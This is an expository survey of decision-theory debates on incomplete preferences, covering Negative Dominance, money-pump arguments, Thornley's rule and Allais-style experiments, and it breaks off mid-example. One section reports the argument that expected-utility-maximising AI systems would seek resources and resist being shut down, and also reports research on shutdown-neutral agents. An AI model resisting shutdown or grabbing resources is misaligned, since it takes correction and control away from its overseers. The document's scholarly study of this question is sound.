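This preference violates Negative Dominance, which allows her to prefer the game only if she prefers one of its prizes to what she has. Narrowing the range of weights would not prevent the violation. If w were between 0.45 and 0.55, she would still violate the principle by preferring a coin flip between trading 10 marbles for 11 matchsticks and trading 10 matchsticks for 11 marbles to what she has. The graduate also violated it when she preferred a coin toss between law and music to teaching.

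The argument for Negative Dominance is that Mira cares about a gamble only because of what she might win. She has no special liking for coin flips, and she will receive one of the prizes, not their average. So it seems she should prefer the game only if she prefers one of its prizes to what she has. Lederman also imagines offering her a choice among the heads trade, the tails trade and keeping what she has. She has no preference among them. It would be strange if replacing the two trades with a coin flip between them made the choice easy.

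Levi's rule makes this less strange. It lets Mira turn down either trade when it is offered alone, but forbids her to keep what she has when both are on offer, just as it forbade the graduate to teach. Lederman finds this implausible.

### Deriving the preference from simpler gambles

A defender of Negative Dominance could reject sets of utility functions, so Lederman derives the same preference without them. The derivation assumes that Mira values each good linearly, so that a tenth marble matters to her as much as a fourth, and that she neither seeks nor avoids risk. If every prize in a gamble includes the same number of marbles, she is then indifferent between the gamble and receiving that number of marbles with the average number of matchsticks. The same holds with the two goods reversed. This reasoning does not apply directly to the Hard Game, whose prizes differ in both goods.

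The derivation uses a fair four-sided die.

| Die | Original roll | Improved roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −4 marbles |

1. A coin flip to win or lose four matchsticks averages zero, so Mira is indifferent between it and keeping what she has. The same is true of a coin flip to win or lose four marbles.
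2. Suppose another coin determines which of these flips she plays. By independence, she is still indifferent between playing and keeping what she has. The two tosses together have four equally likely results, which are those of the original die roll, so she is indifferent between that roll and keeping what she has.
3. The improved roll adds four marbles when the die lands on 2 and four matchsticks when it lands on 4. She prefers it to the original roll, and therefore to keeping what she has.
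4. In the improved roll, 2 and 3 both give her four marbles, and cost her four matchsticks and none respectively. She is indifferent between an even chance of these results and gaining four marbles for two matchsticks. Similarly, she is indifferent between an even chance of the results for 1 and 4 and gaining four matchsticks for two marbles.
5. By independence, we can replace each pair of results with the matching trade. This turns the improved roll into the Hard Game, so she is indifferent between them. By transitivity, she prefers the Hard Game to keeping what she has.

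In the earlier paper on independence, Lederman proves that the conflict also arises for people who dislike risk or who value each extra marble less than the last. The proof requires only that any gamble over one good is worth some definite amount of that good, between the best and worst prizes, and that for any amount between a larger and a smaller one, some gamble between those two is worth exactly that amount.

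The assumption about gambles over a single good gives a new reason to doubt Statewise Maximality. Suppose Mira can take one of two coin flips. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The matchstick flip averages zero and the marble flip averages a gain of one marble, so she should prefer the marble flip. But she cannot rank losing four matchsticks against losing two marbles, or winning four matchsticks against winning four marbles, so under Statewise Maximality she need not prefer the marble flip.

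Lederman points out an even odder result of Hare's deferentialism, which lets Mira use a different weight in each state. She could value matchsticks at 0.2 each if the coin lands heads and 0.8 each if it lands tails. She could then refuse a coin flip that wins her three matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails, because half of 0.6 is less than half of 0.8. This is odd because the bet involves only matchsticks, so she doesn't need to compare them with marbles.

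### The case for giving up Negative Dominance

Mira has to give up either Negative Dominance or independence, unless her mistake is having gaps in her preferences. The best case for giving up Negative Dominance is an example from Francis and Gustafsson, in which someone with a job offer must choose how the employer will pay them.

| | Salary | Days of vacation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | $160,000 | 35 |
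| Mystery offer, heads | $100,000 | 55 |
| Mystery offer, tails | $200,000 | 5 |

The plain offer has a higher salary and more vacation than the mystery offer's average of $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both linearly would presumably prefer it. But they may not prefer it to either of the other packages on its own. The $200,000 package is better than the plain offer if a day of vacation is worth $1,000 to them, and the $100,000 package is better if a day is worth $4,000. Someone who cannot narrow the value of a day further than that range has a gap between the plain offer and each of the other packages, so their preference for the plain offer over the mystery offer violates Negative Dominance.

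This preference is easier to accept than Mira's because we can explain it without mentioning coin flips. The person expects $10,000 more and five more days of vacation from the plain offer. Francis and Gustafsson say that Negative Dominance involves an "overall-ranking fetish" because it makes people care about whether they prefer an outcome overall, not just about the pay and vacation that make it attractive.

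A defender of Negative Dominance can reply that nobody will receive the average package. The mystery offer provides a long vacation only with low pay, and an average leaves this out. Lederman makes the same point with the Easy Game, in which Mira gains four of each good on heads and loses two of each on tails. The Easy Game has the same average as the Hard Game, but Mira prefers one of the Easy Game's prizes to what she has. The job example is therefore convincing only if we may add up the prospects for pay and for vacation separately, even though the person will receive them together.

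Another of Francis and Gustafsson's examples relies less on averages. Suppose one population is better than another if its members have a higher quality of life, unless the populations differ greatly in size, in which case they are incomparable. A and B both have a higher quality of life than C, but A is much smaller than C and B is larger than C by the same amount. A coin flip between A and B has the same expected size as C and guarantees a higher quality of life. It seems better than C, although neither A nor B is better than C on its own. Mira, by contrast, might end up with fewer marbles or fewer matchsticks.

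Lederman accepts that independence is plausible but wants an explanation of why Mira must prefer a game when she prefers none of its prizes. Broome's view that hard cases are vague provides one. At every weight between 0.2 and 0.8, at least one of the trades is better than keeping what she has, and the possible gain is greater than the possible loss. So the game can be definitely better even though neither trade is definitely better. Someone who agrees with Raz that the options are truly incomparable cannot give this explanation.

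### Lederman's theory without independence

Someone who keeps Negative Dominance needs another theory of how to choose between gambles. Lederman's proposal restricts the use of averages. An agent is indifferent between a gamble and its average if, for every pair of prizes in the gamble, she prefers one or is indifferent between the two. This rule applies to the Easy Game, so Mira prefers playing it to keeping what she has, but it does not apply to the Hard Game, because she cannot rank the two trades. The theory also includes Stochastic Dominance, so it requires the traveller to take the extra dollar in Hare's puzzle.

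Lederman proves that these two principles are consistent with Negative Dominance. The proof is for an agent who ranks two bundles only when one contains at least as much of both goods. It also works for Mira if we describe each bundle by its values at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 instead of by its numbers of marbles and matchsticks, because she weakly prefers one bundle to another exactly when both of the first bundle's values are at least as high.

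On this theory, the derivation fails in two places, because Mira need not be indifferent between the original die roll and keeping what she has, nor between the improved roll and the Hard Game. Dropping either requirement would be enough to block the derivation, and Lederman leaves open whether a similar theory could keep the other. The theory also has no simple formula, comparable to expected utility, for ranking gambles in general.

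Other theories reject independence to allow for people who dislike risk, as in the Allais paradox, but they usually permit violations without requiring them. Lederman's theory requires a person with Mira's gaps to violate independence even if she is neutral about risk, and Lederman has no explanation of why she should.

Repeated play also makes it harder to defend refusing the game. Suppose Mira can play ten times and has enough marbles and matchsticks to cover any losses. She ends up with a collection she prefers to her original one if the coin lands heads three to seven times, and the probability of that is about 89%. With a hundred games, she is almost certain to end up with a collection she prefers. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer ten games to none, because she prefers some of the possible results to her original collection. If she does prefer ten games to none, it is hard to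 see why she should not also prefer one game to none.

### Does the puzzle show that preferences must be complete?

A person with a single weight never faces this conflict. Whatever the weight is, at least one trade is worth 1 or more. She prefers that trade to keeping what she has, so she can prefer the Hard Game without violating Negative Dominance. We could therefore treat the puzzle as an argument that rational preferences are complete.

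Lederman thinks the puzzle gives only a little support to the conclusion that preferences must be complete. Suppose Mira knows that one of the trades and her present collection are incomparable. If nothing else is at stake, she can reasonably ignore advice to form a preference between them. On this view, the puzzle shows that preferences must be complete only if it also shows that betterness is complete.

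A version of the puzzle arises for betterness if we replace matchsticks and marbles with achievement and happiness, and ask whether a coin flip between two lives is better for Mira than the life she has. But Lederman doubts that we can learn much about the lives themselves from puzzles about gambles. We can easily say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more. Comparing the worth of two casino gambles is much harder, and there may be no answer, but this gives us no reason to doubt our ranking of the bundles.

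### Two people and two careers

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) give a more direct argument that betterness is complete. Suppose life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, and remain so if the artist earns slightly more. A fair coin determines Patricia's and Paul's careers, and we must choose between two lotteries.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1: Patricia | artist | banker |
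| Lottery 1: Paul | banker | artist |
| Lottery 2: Patricia | artist + $1,000 | banker |
| Lottery 2: Paul | artist + $1,000 | banker |

Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 produces two slightly richer artists or two bankers. If the two lives are incomparable, neither outcome of Lottery 2 seems better than either outcome of Lottery 1. Negative Dominance, now applied to what is better instead of what someone prefers, then implies that Lottery 2 is not better.

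But each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, and Lottery 2 adds $1,000 if they become an artist. Tarsney and colleagues use a principle called Personal Good, which says that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The principle applies only when each person's chance of existing is the same in both lotteries. It also counts one prospect as better than another only when the first stochastically dominates the second, so it requires almost no assumptions about risk. Lottery 2 meets these conditions, so Personal Good implies that it is better.

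Negative Dominance and Personal Good together imply that no two lives are incomparable, given two further assumptions. The first is that if two outcomes differ only in whether one person has life A or life B, and those lives are incomparable, then the outcomes are incomparable too. The second is that we can slightly improve or worsen some outcome without making it comparable with the others. The argument does not use independence or the assumption that anyone values anything linearly.

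The same argument applies if we replace one of the lives with never existing, or the two people with two groups. It therefore also challenges the view that adding a person to a population can make the new population incomparable with the original, and the view that total welfare and equality have no exact rate of exchange.

Tarsney and colleagues also show how to extend a complete ranking of outcomes to lotteries. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of two outcomes, and we replace the second with an equally good one that involves entirely different people. We then move those people into the same state as the people in the first outcome, leaving nobody in the other state. Everyone still has the same prospects, so Personal Good implies that the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one. If we do this to two lotteries, we can rank them by comparing the single populated outcome of each.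 This extension also requires transitivity, Stochastic Dominance and the assumption that any large enough group of people could bring about an outcome of any given value.

### If one of the principles is false

Some egalitarians reject Personal Good. Suppose a coin flip gives two people a welfare of 1 each on heads and 0 each on tails. A second flip gives one person slightly more than 1 on heads and the other person the same amount on tails, and whoever doesn't get it gets 0. Under Personal Good, the second flip is better because it gives both people better prospects, but the first guarantees equality. One may also doubt that people benefit from how their lives might have gone. Neither objection depends on incomparability, so Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe in incomparable lives have more reason to reject Negative Dominance than Personal Good.

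They suggest a weaker replacement. One lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable completion of the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, two richer artists are better than one artist and one banker, and if the banker's life is better, two bankers are better than that mixed pair. Lottery 2 therefore passes this test. So does the Hard Game, because at every weight at least one of the trades is better. The replacement suits Broome's view particularly well. But it means abandoning the defence of the left box in Hare's puzzle, since anyone who rejects Negative Dominance must also reject the stronger principle that compares gambles state by state.

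Negative Dominance and Personal Good can also conflict when every life has an exact welfare level. Suppose a lottery determines how many groups of people exist, with one person in the first group, two in the second, four in the third and so on without limit. In each outcome, each person in the last group has a welfare of −1 and everyone in the earlier groups has 1. The total is always −1, because each group has one more member than all the earlier groups combined. We can choose the probabilities so that anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a welfare of 1. If we reverse every welfare level, the total is always 1, but the chance of a good life for anyone who exists falls to a third. Personal Good favours the first lottery, although every outcome of the second has a higher total. If a higher total is better, at least one of the principles has exceptions even without incomparable lives.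 This weakens the case for relying on both in the example of Patricia and Paul.

### What is good and what a person may prefer

The conclusion of the revised paper, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024), is about which lives are better for people and which outcomes are morally better. Even if that conclusion is true, Patricia may have no preference between the careers, because she cannot tell which would be better for her or because she also cares about things other than her own good. Showing that her lack of preference is irrational would require further argument.

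We also can't turn the argument into one about preferences just by replacing the people with goals. Personal Good is plausible because Patricia and Paul each have interests, and neither has a reason to object to a lottery that improves both their prospects. Marbles and matchsticks have no interests, and Lederman doubts that we should treat an agent's goals as though they did. Someone can therefore accept Personal Good and still deny that Mira must prefer a gamble that improves her prospects for both marbles and matchsticks.

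## Whether an agent with preferential gaps can be exploited

The traveller, the graduate and Mira have so far mostly made one choice at a time. Over several choices, a preferential gap can leave an agent with less than she could have had, as in Peterson's pump against prospectism. Suppose the traveller holds a skiing voucher and a dollar, and her gap between skiing and the beach survives a dollar or two on either side. A host tells her in advance that he will make up to two offers, which are the first two trades of that pump:

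1. She can swap the skiing voucher and the dollar for a beach voucher. If she refuses, the host leaves.
2. If she accepts, she can then swap the beach voucher for a skiing voucher, without the dollar.

In this decision tree, she ends up with skiing plus a dollar if she refuses the first offer, the beach if she accepts only the first, and skiing without the dollar if she accepts both. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she gives away a dollar for nothing.

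She doesn't have to make both swaps. If she tosses a coin at each offer, she has a 50% chance of keeping skiing plus a dollar, a 25% chance of the beach and a 25% chance of plain skiing. Only plain skiing is worse than something she could have had.

Cyclic preferences are more dangerous. Suppose someone prefers skiing to the beach, the beach to a safari, and a safari to skiing. A host could charge them a cent for each swap until they were back where they started, though a person who foresaw this might refuse the first swap. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes one that works even on people who look ahead. The person starts with a skiing voucher, and the host offers to leave them alone if they pay a dollar. If they refuse, he offers to swap the voucher for a beach one, and if they refuse that too, for a safari one.

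The person can work out that they would accept the safari, since they prefer it to skiing. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between the beach and a safari, and they would take the beach. That makes the first offer a choice between skiing minus a dollar and the beach. If they prefer skiing to the beach by more than a dollar, they pay. They could have kept the voucher for free by refusing every offer, but they lose the dollar because they act on a strict preference at each step.

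### Making a cautious traveller pay

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. He agrees that the host's two offers are not forcing. But he argues that a rational traveller would have to refuse the first of them, and then uses her caution to build a pump that is forcing. The argument for refusing runs as follows:

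1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so making both swaps is irrational.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational, unless the fault lies in the agent's beliefs or preferences.
3. The second swap is not irrational. By then she can no longer get skiing plus a dollar, and she does not prefer the beach to plain skiing.
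4. So if she makes both swaps, the first one was irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if she goes on to keep the beach voucher.

More generally, she should avoid any course that might leave her with something worse and could not get her anything better. Suppose she starts with a skiing voucher and two dollars, and the host makes up to four offers.

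| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | skiing + $1 | second offer |
| Second | skiing | third offer |
| Third | beach + $1 | fourth offer |
| Fourth | beach | keeps skiing + $2 |

She reasons backwards from the last offer.

- **Fourth offer:** she cannot rank the beach against skiing plus two dollars, so she might do either.
- **Third offer:** refusing might leave her with the plain beach holiday, which is worse than the beach plus a dollar, and could not get her anything she prefers to the beach plus a dollar. Caution requires her to accept.
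- **Second offer:** she is really choosing between skiing and the beach plus a dollar, so she might do either.
- **First offer:** refusing might leave her with plain skiing, which is worse than skiing plus a dollar, and could not get her anything she prefers to skiing plus a dollar. Caution requires her to accept.

She therefore gives up a dollar at the start, although she could have kept both dollars by refusing all four offers. If her gap is wide enough that larger sums don't close it, the host can run many such rounds in a row and charge her a large amount to avoid them.

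The argument also assumes that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is. And it assumes that rational preferences would not lead to irrational choices in any possible situation, so it does not matter how unlikely she is to meet such a host.

Rabinowicz has questioned the second step. Suppose the traveller is undecided between two rankings, one that puts the beach above both versions of the skiing holiday and one that puts it below both. Swapping skiing plus a dollar for the beach is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping the beach for plain skiing is an improvement on the second. But making both swaps is a mistake on either ranking, so each choice may be permissible even though the series is not. Gustafsson replies that if no single choice in the series is irrational, the rule against the series could never guide the agent when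 choosing. This reply assumes that a rule of rationality must guide individual choices, and someone who follows Levi's rule may reasonably think that rationality also applies to whole plans.

The fifth step oddly implies that the traveller may not make the first swap even if she always settles such conflicts in favour of the beach, and knows this about herself, and so can be certain that the swap will not leave her worse off. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling. He thinks it seems so because of a different thought, that it would be irrational for her to depart from her habit at the second offer. That thought conflicts with the third step.

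### Letting past choices count

The third step relies on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still open, not on those the agent has passed up. The economist Michael Mandler had argued in 2005 that incomplete preferences need not lead to losses if the agent takes her past choices into account.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a simple rule of this kind, under which an agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The traveller who has swapped skiing plus a dollar for the beach will then keep the beach.

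The rule also defeats the four-offer pump. She refuses the beach at the fourth offer because she has already turned down the beach plus a dollar, and she refuses plain skiing at the second because she has already turned down skiing plus a dollar. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to skiing plus two dollars or the beach plus a dollar. Skiing plus two dollars is better than the skiing plus a dollar she would get by accepting, and the beach plus a dollar is not worse, so the same caution that made her pay now requires her to refuse the first offer.

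Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent choose against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose the rule forbids plain skiing because she has turned down skiing plus a dollar, and the only alternative is staying at home, which she likes less than plain skiing. By transitivity, she prefers skiing plus a dollar to both remaining options, so she would not have turned it down if she had foreseen this choice.

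The condition about knowing the offers is important. Suppose she takes the beach voucher, the resort unexpectedly closes, and the host offers plain skiing as a replacement. If she follows the rule literally, she stays at home even though she would rather ski, so the rule needs an exception for surprises.

A person with cyclic preferences could also plan to refuse every offer, but they would have to turn down a safari they prefer to skiing. The traveller with a gap uses her plan only to settle choices that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson discusses a similar proposal, on which an agent follows her plan as long as she does not prefer to abandon it. He accepts that this would block his money pump if rationality required it, but he doubts that it does. At the fourth offer, the beach plus a dollar is no longer available, so he sees nothing irrational about taking the beach. Refusing it because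 of what she could have had would mean treating a sunk cost as a reason.

People usually object to honouring sunk costs because it leads to choices they like less, such as sitting through a bad film because they have paid for it. The traveller, however, gives up nothing she prefers when she refuses the beach. Still, Gustafsson claims only that taking the beach would not be irrational, which may be true even if refusing it is also reasonable. His pump shows that an agent with gaps can lose money for certain if she is cautious in the way he describes and ignores the options she has turned down. An agent with the same gaps can avoid the loss by following Thornley's rule. The two results are compatible, and they leave open whether a rational agent must ignore her past.

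*Money-Pump Arguments* has not settled the debate over the completeness axiom in other fields. In psychology, *Choices without preferences* (2025) denies that the axiom is normatively compelling and develops an account of rational choice without it.

### Does the rule complete her preferences?

Gustafsson argues that if an agent can escape a money pump only by changing her preferences, her original preferences still seem irrational. Some of Thornley's critics think that his rule changes preferences in this way. They ask how following the rule differs from preferring the beach, since the traveller will reliably choose the beach over plain skiing once she has swapped skiing plus a dollar for the beach.

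If preferring one thing to another just means reliably choosing it, there is no difference at that moment. But her choice depends on her earlier choices. If someone offered her skiing or the beach before she had made any, she might still take either. She might also swap skiing for the beach, swap it back, and then refuse to exchange skiing for the beach plus a dollar. The rule permits this because skiing is no worse than anything she has turned down. No utility function over the holidays permits all three choices, because the first two swaps would mean that skiing and the beach had equal utility, and she would then take the beach plus a dollar over skiing.

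Gambles provide another test of whether following the rule gives the traveller a new preference. Suppose one ticket gives a 60% chance of the beach and a 40% chance of skiing, and another gives the reverse. Someone who preferred the beach would pay a little to exchange the second ticket for the first. The traveller has no reason to pay, even if she would keep a beach voucher after turning down skiing plus a dollar. If preferences are judgements that explain choices, following the rule does not give her a new one.

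The objection has more force over a lifetime. Once she turns down an option, the rule stops her from later choosing anything worse than it. If she remembers every option she has turned down and faces enough choices, she may end up behaving like someone with complete preferences. Thornley accepts this, but says it might take a very long time or never happen. The rule would then complete her preferences gradually and only where her choices required it, whereas the axiom requires a complete ranking from the start.

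The defence of gaps also depends on transitivity, and Gustafsson's money-pump argument for transitivity assumes completeness. Suppose the traveller prefers skiing to the beach and the beach to a safari, but has a gap between skiing and a safari. A host lets her choose between skiing and a safari. If she takes the safari, he lets her pay a cent to swap it for the beach, and another cent to swap the beach for skiing. She could end up with skiing minus two cents. But if she looks ahead, she sees that choosing the safari leads to this outcome, so she takes skiing at the start. This pump fails, and anyone who defends gaps with Thornley's proof needs another reason to accept transitivity.

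### What the theorems say about AI systems

The dispute became prominent because of an argument about artificial intelligence. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept trades that leave it worse off. Capable AI systems will presumably avoid such trades, so we should expect them to behave like expected-utility maximisers. Many people expect such maximisers to seek resources and resist being switched off when doing so helps them achieve their goals.

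Writers who used the argument often said that "coherence theorems" proved its first step. Thornley replied in 2023 that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not cover what happens to agents who violate their axioms. Dutch book arguments show that people with certain inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that are sure to lose money, but these arguments restrict beliefs, not preferences. The closest is the complete class theorem, which applies to policies for acting on observations. It shows that if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, then the policy maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

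Yudkowsky answered that a trader could exploit a gap by swapping the two options in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since an agent with no preference between them would not object. Thornley's rule is a reply to this, because it lets the agent object to the second swap based on what it gave up in the first. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was not coherent and still did not lose out. He pointed out that a rock never loses out, but only because it has no preferences.

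If the traveller knows the offers and follows Thornley's rule, she never ends up with less than she could have had, even though no single utility function describes her preferences. This refutes the claim that every agent without a utility function will fall into such losses. It does not show whether the methods people use to build AI systems would produce an agent like her.

### Completing preferences by contract

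In 2019 the researcher John Wentworth proposed modeling an agent with gaps as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over trades. This is the committee from the multi-utility theorem, now making a series of trades. The group moves from one option to another only if every member agrees, so it never returns to an option it has traded away. Wentworth took this as evidence that an agent could avoid exploitation without a utility function. In 2023 he changed his mind, and he and David Lorell argued that the members would do better if they signed a contract.

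In their example, John and David must share a pizza. Both like sausage most and cheese least. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. The following utilities fit these rankings.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

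The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. Suppose a shop is equally likely to send mushroom or anchovy. If mushroom arrives, the shop offers to exchange it for anchovy, and John vetoes the exchange. If anchovy arrives, the shop offers to exchange it for pepperoni, and David vetoes the exchange. They therefore eat whatever arrives. David's expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, and John's is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

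Before the pizza arrives, they could agree to give up these two vetoes. They would then have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John. Both would gain half a point, and the pair would then rank all the toppings: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The agreement has to change if the shop sends mushroom only 20% of the time. Keeping the vetoes gives David an expected utility of 2.6 and John 1.2. If both gave up their vetoes, David's would fall to 2.2, because he would usually lose his anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomise the contract. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter. The chance of anchovy stays at 80%, but the other 20% is pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility rises to 2.8 and John's to 1.4.

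Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever a gap remains after one option is replaced by a better one, as the gap with anchovy does when pepperoni replaces mushroom. A group that can make binding agreements therefore has a reason to keep completing its preferences until no such gap remains, and a utility function can then represent them. If David happens to keep his veto, for example, the pair still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but a function can give both the same number because no other topping lies between them.

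The contract has the same structure as Hare's puzzle. Whichever pizza arrives, John and David do not prefer the exchange, so Statewise Maximality does not require them to prefer signing. Stochastic Dominance does require it, because signing replaces a chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni. Someone who thinks the traveller must take the box with the dollar should therefore agree that John and David would do better with the contract.

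This loss does not show that John and David need complete preferences. Thornley replied that it comes from using vetoes without looking ahead. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and know that they can exchange it for anchovy and then exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. The veto rule blocks the first exchange, so they keep the mushroom. A group that plans would make both exchanges, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Thornley therefore adds to his rule that the agent may not settle for anything worse than what another available series of trades would bring. In the example with one exchange, John and David could likewise choose a plan before they know which pizza will arrive.

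Planning requires knowing which trades lie ahead, and Wentworth doubts that real agents usually know this. Thornley answers that an uncertain agent can treat a future offer as part of a gamble. Suppose the traveller thinks that taking the beach gives her a 50% chance of later swapping it for skiing plus a dollar. She can then compare plain skiing with a gamble between the beach and skiing plus a dollar. If she prefers the gamble, she takes it, and if she prefers neither, she is free to choose either. On this approach, a plan is bad only if she prefers the prospect of another plan. One commenter preferred to judge plans by the strict state-by-state principle, which leads to the cycles that Francis and Gustafsson found.

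Even for an agent that cannot plan, completing its preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose a traveller without foresight must choose between skiing and the beach. Half of all hosts later offer skiing plus a dollar to people who took the beach, and the other half offer the beach plus a dollar to people who took skiing. If she takes skiing with probability p, her chance of missing a better version of the holiday she took is

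0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first kind of host made up 60% of the total, always choosing the beach would lower this to 40%. Wentworth expects offers to be uneven in realistic environments with many possible trades, which is plausible. His argument therefore gives a designer a reason to complete the preferences of an agent that uses vetoes and cannot plan. It gives an agent that can plan much less reason to complete its own.

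Thornley concedes that such an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps either. He hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down, since an agent with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown would not use resources to change when it is shut down. But if the agent also sees no loss in acquiring a preference, the gap may not last.

### Would AI systems avoid exploitation anyway?

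In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) assesses the wider argument that AI systems will behave as though they maximise expected utility. He asks what future systems will do, whereas Gustafsson asks whether an agent with preferential gaps is rational. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model these systems' behaviour, but he does not defend this in detail. His main objections to the wider argument do not depend on gaps.

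Nobody has shown that an agent that violates continuity must suffer a sure loss. Suppose a system would pay any fixed amount to avoid even the smallest chance of some terrible outcome. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance, a 0.01% chance, or a far smaller one. That may look unwise, but the system gets a lower risk for its penny, and Bales sees no easy way for others to exploit it.

He also doubts that capable agents always become immune to exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. A board is not a single agent, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that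 an organisation can survive competition without a consistent ranking.

Exploitable preferences cause harm mainly when someone knows about them, wants to profit from them and controls the things the agent would trade for. A person who meets those conditions could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, which also work on agents with complete preferences. Satisfying the axioms is also difficult, because computing the best option becomes intractable when an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world. Developers could spend the same effort on other abilities, such as reasoning about financial markets.

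A system that designs its successor may have a further reason not to remove a violation. Bales points out that if the system has cyclic preferences, a successor without the cycle will sometimes pay for an exchange that is worse by the original system's preferences. This reason is weaker for a system with gaps, because it could give its successor any one of the utility functions in its own set. The successor would then never choose an option that every function in the set ranks below another available option.

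Bales's last objection is that we learn nothing about an agent just by calling it an expected-utility maximiser, because any behaviour fits some choice of probabilities and utilities. We could give the traveller a utility function if we counted "the beach after turning down skiing plus a dollar" as a different outcome from "the beach". But that function would not give an exchange rate between the holidays or help us predict her choices after a different history.

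He accepts a weaker conclusion, that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably move AI systems closer to maximising expected utility. He expects the effect to be greatest in situations that a system faces often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. A system could therefore have settled rates of exchange for the goods it trades every day and still have preferential gaps among other goods.

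## What experiments show about people's preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded how often people fail to rank two options as a factual question. Economists and psychologists have since tested all the axioms on people, usually with gambles for small sums of money. Their early experiments mostly tested independence and transitivity, and only later ones asked people whether they could rank the options at all.

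### Two famous violations

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that tests independence. The usual version in dollars has four gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B because they do not want to risk losing a certain million. The same people often prefer D to C, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and $5 million is a far bigger prize. No utility function allows both preferences. If "nothing" has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that

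u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m), or 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m).

Preferring D to C means that 0.10·u($5m) is greater than 0.11·u($1m), which is the opposite.

Preferring A to B but D to C violates the independence axiom. A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million. If we replace that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing, A becomes C and B becomes D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Leonard Savage broke one of his own axioms when Allais questioned him in 1952. He then decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer.

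The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described another violation, the preference reversal, in 1971. A later study offered people two bets, an 8/9 chance of $4 and a 1/9 chance of $40. When choosing between them, 71% of people took the safer bet, but 67% put a higher price on the long shot, so at least 38% must have done both.

Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. If those prices match what the bets are worth to her, she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, finds the long shot exactly as good as $6, prefers $6 to $3.50, and finds $3.50 exactly as good as the safer bet. By transitivity, she would have to prefer the safer bet to itself.

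In a preference reversal, a person chooses a safer bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded in 1990 that most reversals happen because people overprice the long shot, and that only about a tenth come from intransitive preferences. Another possibility is that the person has no exact price for the long shot. If any price from $2 to $6 seems acceptable to her, she may name $6 and still choose the safer bet. Experiments on this idea have had mixed results, as Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) note in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. *Choices without preferences*, a psychological account of rational choice, applies incomplete preferences to a range of such anomalies.

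### Measuring consistency over many choices

Researchers can test one axiom with two pairs of gambles, but they usually assume the others hold. In a newer method, each person divides a budget many times at different prices, and researchers then check whether any utility function fits all the choices.

Suppose someone has $60 to spend on tickets in each of two rounds. A heads ticket pays $4 if a fair coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays $4 if it lands tails.

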